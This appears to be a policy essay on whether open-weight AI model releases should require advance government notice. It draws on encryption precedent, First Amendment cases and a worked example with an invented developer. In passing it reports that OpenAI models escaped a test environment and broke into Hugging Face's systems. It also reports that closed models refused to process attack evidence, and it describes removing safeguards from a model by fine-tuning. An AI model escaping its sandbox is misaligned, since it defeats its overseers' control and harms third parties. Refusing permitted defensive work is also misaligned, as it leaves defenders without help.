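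In July 2024, NTIA reported that it had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, a conclusion that Fortune (2024) presented as no need for restrictions "for now". NTIA instead proposed that the government continually collect evidence about the risks, compare it with agreed warning signs and act if those signs appeared, with possible actions including limits on access to a model's weights.

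As part of this monitoring, NTIA recommended that the government develop criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights became widely available. This is the only measure in the table that would have required more checking before an open-weight release than before a hosted launch. However, NTIA did not set the criteria itself, and its recommendation imposed no duty on any developer.

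The government never carried it out. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, which also ended the compulsory reporting. In his AI Action Plan that July, he told agencies to encourage open-weight models.

### Notice of published encryption code

An older US rule requires notice of publication itself. The government long treated strong encryption as a military technology and restricted its export, and programmers who wanted to put encryption code online challenged those restrictions in court. In 2000 the Commerce Department compromised by letting anyone publish encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, without a licence if they notified the department and the NSA.

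The publisher must email the agencies the code's internet address or a copy of the code by the time of publication, but does not have to wait for an answer. Once the publisher has sent the email, the code is no longer subject to export controls. The agencies therefore have a record of what is available and where, but they cannot examine the code before everyone else.

In March 2021 the department narrowed the duty to "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has published. A programmer who posts an ordinary implementation of a standard method no longer has to give notice. This cut paperwork for software the agencies already understood, while still requiring notice of code that might contain something new to them.

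## Should notice rules differ by release mode?

There are four main answers. Some writers want stricter rules for open weights because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Some want the same rules for every model above a certain level of capability, and others would exempt open weights altogether. Thinking Machines proposes no fixed rule but wants evidence each time a developer widens access. Most of these writers are arguing about testing, licences or bans, which require more from developers than notice does.

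### Stricter rules because release is final

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable. They expect most models to pass. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any kind of open release.

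Özcan and colleagues worry about inconsistency between developers. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4, a hosted model, might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. The comparison shows that one company's precautions achieve little if another publishes a similar model without them. It doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous, because, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons.

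Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. An independent body would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the fields in which people would use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would decide the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

Toh and Jain would allow open weights for models in the lowest tier, possibly for those in the middle tier, and not for those in the top tier. A company could not get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it a teaching aid. Within each tier, only models whose safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning would get the broadest access, and few open-weight models could pass that test today.

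Neither proposal is a notice rule, but both would need one, because nobody can assess a model before its release without knowing it exists.

Critics reply that such schemes amount to bans. Nobel and colleagues point to California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety certifications and continuing duties after release, but a developer of open weights cannot monitor or repair other people's copies. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to bills in Congress that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release and make it a crime to upload or even download the others. These are good objections to duties that continue after publication and to Toh and Jain's top tier, but not to earlier notice, because a developer can do everything it requires before uploading the files.

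Toh and Jain concede that restricting access concentrates AI in fewer hands. In an industry letter signed in July 2026, Microsoft and others made the same complaint about relying on a few closed models, each of which could fail or suffer a breach. But a month's delay would concentrate AI much less than a permanent restriction would.

### The same duties for every capable model

MacCarthy regards publishing the weights as a separate business decision that should not affect a developer's safety duties. Ordinary use of a model carries foreseeable risks whether it is open or closed, so he wants the government to review both. Amodei demands testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for the same reason.

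One objection is that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy takes this seriously, and describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered. (The test shows that the refusals were gone, but not that the answer was correct or usable.) MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that nobody concludes closed models should have none.

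His reply overlooks Toh and Jain's point that a provider can detect and stop such an attack on a hosted model but not on a downloaded copy. A better answer to the objection is adversarial fine-tuning, which tests the model with its safeguards already removed.

Applying the same duties to both kinds of release can also leave the gap found in the EU's rules, where notice of a hosted model does not cover a later release of its weights. MacCarthy's principle does not require that gap, because a rule could apply to every capable model and still require notice before each major change in who can access it.

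### The case for exempting open weights

MacCarthy attributes the reported US exemption partly to a campaign against threatened restrictions on Chinese open models, led by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a group of start-ups. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump that a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few dominant American providers. MacCarthy agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign went too far by also keeping open models out of the safety review.

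Oktenli defends the exemption in the Washington Examiner. He argues that tests of the original files soon become obsolete, and that mandatory reviews would favour large companies over small developers and research groups because large companies can absorb months of legal and compliance costs. He also says China would gain from any policy that made American open models slower or more expensive to release.

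The strength of this argument depends on what the rule requires. Sending the government a launch date and some test results takes little time. A waiting period is more of a burden because rivals can release models in the meantime. Two competing Chinese models came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. A review that needs specialists and a lot of computing power could be too much for a small company unless the government paid for it. Oktenli has a good case against a long compulsory review, but a much weaker one against notice.

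An exemption can also hurt the companies it is meant to help. According to Stan, the coalition that wants the White House framework published argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. Some open-weight companies already fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Offering these companies an optional review on published terms would address that fear better than exempting them.

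R Street Institute argues that restricting one model does not contain a capability. After Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle soon got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models together. The comparison probably overstates the older models' ability, because the firms were searching software in which Mythos had already found flaws. Even if the comparison were fair, it would support lighter notice rules for models that add little to what people can already download, but not an exemption for a model that adds a lot.

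R Street also warns that restrictions send users to Chinese models. Its main evidence is the worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which, unlike notice before a launch, took away models that customers were already using.

Supporters of open weights have a better example of their value for defence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to help contain the attack, because the leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. This is a strong argument against banning open-weight models, but it is less relevant to notice rules, since the Chinese model was already available when Hugging Face needed it.

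The signatories of the July letter want protections tied to demonstrated harms. They do not mention notice, so they could support a light notice duty without contradicting the letter.

Oktenli's own alternative comes close to advance notice. He would encourage open-weight developers to provide reproducible test results, details of training and fine-tuning, and hashes (digital fingerprints that identify the exact files). If developers sent these to the government a month before release, officials would have most of what a good notice contains. He also writes that "capability should trigger scrutiny", which is hard to reconcile with exempting even the most capable models because of how developers release them.

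### Evidence before each widening of access

Thinking Machines proposes that developers widen access in stages, and only as far as the evidence supports. This suits the problem better than a single decision before launch, because some evidence appears only once people use the model. But it has a serious weakness as a rule, because the developer decides what counts as enough evidence. A competitor in a hurry could adopt the same principle and always conclude that the evidence supports release.

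Notice would make the approach easier to check. If developers had to tell the government before moving from an API to open weights, and explain what they had learned while hosting the model, officials could at least question a weak case for release.

### Is publishing weights protected speech?

In the United States, a developer might challenge any of these rules under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) told the government that it might have to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the amendment. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, overstates how favourable the cases are to developers when it says that courts have consistently treated computer code as protected speech.

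The best-known case began when the State Department stopped Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, from publishing an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. Bernstein won in the district court, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the program's source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel did not decide whether the same was true of object code, the version a computer runs. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never issued another ruling, so the opinion is not binding.

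Two later decisions do have legal force within their regions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts should also consider what the code does. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that this protection does not guarantee a right to publish. The Second Circuit held that a program for unlocking DVDs was protected but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at the program's function.

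Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are unlike source code. A programmer can read the few lines of code that define a small model, but even an expert learns nothing from reading its weights, a long list of numbers. People publish weights mainly so that computers can run them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise compare weights to object code, although they expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that researchers write and discuss. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against First Amendment protection for weights.

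The best reply is that researchers do learn from weights, including how shallow a model's refusals are. Rozenshtein responds that even if scientific data are protected, the primary use of weights is to run a model. He allows two exceptions. A restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using the model at all, though most people use hosted models and don't need the files. Publishing weights as a protest against AI regulation would also be speech, but the government could still restrict it for an important reason unrelated to the message.

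Rozenshtein's argument is persuasive for the ordinary case of a company releasing a product. But courts have not settled whether weights are protected, so a careful legislator would write a rule that could survive even if they are.

### What if a court does protect weights?

The main danger for the government would then be the doctrine of prior restraint. American courts are more suspicious of orders that stop speech in advance than of penalties that follow it.

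Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. The first, a direct ban on publishing particular material, is almost always unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, however, a district judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, since an order could no longer keep it secret. A court order also couldn't make model weights secret again once they were published.

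The other kind is a licensing system, which Mark and Scher think better describes approval of AI releases. Courts may accept a licensing system if it has clear standards, decides quickly, lets applicants go to court, and makes the government justify a refusal. A secret threshold would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for clear standards.

The reason for refusing a licence matters too. If officials refused because a model explains how to make a biological weapon, a court might say that they were regulating content. The government would then have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, a test known as strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think a rule to prevent biological attacks could pass, citing a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. If the rule ignored content and regulated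 only how developers release models, the government would face an easier test, in which it would need an important interest and would have to leave other ways to communicate. A developer waiting to publish weights could still publish its research and host the model, which should help the government's case.

Mark and Scher are not neutral, since they start from the premise that the government should restrict dangerous models. But Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* reaches a similar conclusion, even though its contributors disagreed about whether SB 1047 was a good bill. It calls the First Amendment criticism of the bill "quite weak".

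### Why notice may stand where a veto falls

A duty only to give notice doesn't restrain publication, because the developer can go ahead even if the government objects. A fixed waiting period delays publication, but if it ends automatically, officials have no discretion to suppress a model they dislike. Courts worry about licences in large part because they give officials that discretion. A veto gives them the most, and is the hardest to defend. The US rule on encryption code is a useful precedent, since it replaced a licence requirement with notice by email and has lasted for more than 25 years. But it was a political compromise, not a court ruling on how much notice the Constitution allows.

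Notice rules raise a different question because they compel companies to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use. The most lenient applies to purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information, and most disclosure rules pass it. Under the middle test, a rule must directly serve a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary. Strict scrutiny applies when the speech is not commercial, and few laws survive it.

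xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, but he applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI might still win. xAI has appealed.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments. A different California law required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, and the Ninth Circuit blocked it because it made businesses give opinions about harmful content. California would have kept those reports confidential, so sending a notice only to officials doesn't remove the problem.

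A notice that gives the model's name, release date, release mode and test scores should therefore be legally safer than one that makes the developer explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Government testers with access to the model could judge for themselves whether that risk is acceptable. Mark and Scher think agencies would need new legislation from Congress to run a compulsory approval system, so a veto would face this legal obstacle even if weights are not speech.

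### Foreign developers

Chinese developers make many of the leading open-weight models, and they can ignore an American notice rule unless they want something from the United States. MacCarthy proposes using access to the American market as leverage, starting with the safety talks with China that he expected to begin in September 2026.

Market access gives the government some influence over a company such as Moonshot. ComplexDiscovery reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that earn large revenues from reselling the hosted model to make a separate agreement, so Moonshot has American business to lose. A developer that only posts free files has much less at stake. Banning the files would also be difficult. Truth on the Market notes that the main emergency law on foreign trade exempts informational materials, and that courts relied on this exemption to block parts of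 the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

Until there is an agreement, a domestic rule would burden only domestic developers. That is a reason to keep waiting periods short, and to shorten them further when a foreign company has already published an equivalent model. But it doesn't justify dropping the notice requirement for developers a government can reach.

### Four designs and one developer

Larkfield, an invented American developer with 120 employees, illustrates what different rules would require. It plans to offer a new model through an API on 1 March and publish its weights on 15 April. With its refusals removed, the model solves 42% of a government hacking test, compared with 40% for the best downloadable model after the same treatment.

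Suppose that notice comes with access for government testers, that Larkfield cannot release the model until the notice period ends, and that the government has no veto.

| Design | What Larkfield must do | Effect on its plans |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold of 35%, with 30 days' notice before first release | Notify by 30 January | None, if the model is nearly finished by then |
| Second notice, 30 days before the weights | Notify again by 16 March | None, because the model is already available through the API |
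| Longer period for weights: 14 days for the API, 60 for the weights | Notify by 14 February for the weights and 15 February for the API | None, but publishing weights without hosting first would need 60 days |
| Relief for any model within 3 points of the best downloadable one | Submit a comparison | It could publish the weights without waiting |

*The capability threshold* exempts developers of weak models and treats open and closed models alike. But Larkfield has to test an altered version of its model to find out whether the rule applies. If the threshold is classified, as in the US scheme, Larkfield has to ask the government, and asking reveals that a model is coming. The larger problem is that a single notice in January gives no definite information about April. Larkfield might not even have decided in January to publish the weights.

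*The second notice* deals with that problem. By 16 March, Larkfield has hosted the model for two weeks and can report any misuse it has found, along with the results of its tests on the altered version. It also sends the files' hashes so that officials can check that the published weights are the ones they tested. If Larkfield has kept training the model since the launch, the hashes will not match and the testers will need the new version. This design gives the government a warning that the EU and Californian rules do not clearly provide, and Larkfield can prepare most of the material while customers use the API.

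*The longer period* of 60 days gives defenders about a 31% chance of a real head start by Commey's formula at the baseline rates, compared with 18% for 30 days, but only if they can use the model from the first day. The burden on Larkfield depends on whether it hosts the model first. To publish the weights directly on 1 March, it would have to notify the government by 31 December, perhaps before it had a model worth testing. Sixty days is also a long time in this market, where Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and its successor 99 days apart.

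*Relief for equivalent models* keeps Larkfield from having to wait when waiting would protect almost nobody. Testers would have to fine-tune both models with equal effort and compare how cheap and easy they are to misuse, as well as their capabilities.

Relief has a more serious flaw, because it would allow the series of small steps that Wallace and colleagues warned about. If Larkfield publishes at 42%, the next developer can publish at 45% without waiting, and others can follow at 48% and 51%. After four releases, anyone can download a model that scores 11 points higher than the old one, and no developer has had to wait. The government could prevent this by fixing the comparison model for a year or by setting a score above which no developer gets relief. Even below that score, developers who get relief from the wait should still have to give notice, so that officials can check the comparison.

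The designs work better together. A capability threshold would decide which developers have to give notice, a second notice would be due 30 days before the weights are released, and capped relief would shorten the wait for models that add little. The government would keep the 60-day period for cases where defenders can start work immediately. Under this combination, Larkfield would send two notices and publish on 15 April as planned, or earlier if it qualified for relief. A developer that published its weights on launch day would bear more of the burden, because it would have no hosted period to wait through. Without the rule, such a release would also give the government the least warning.
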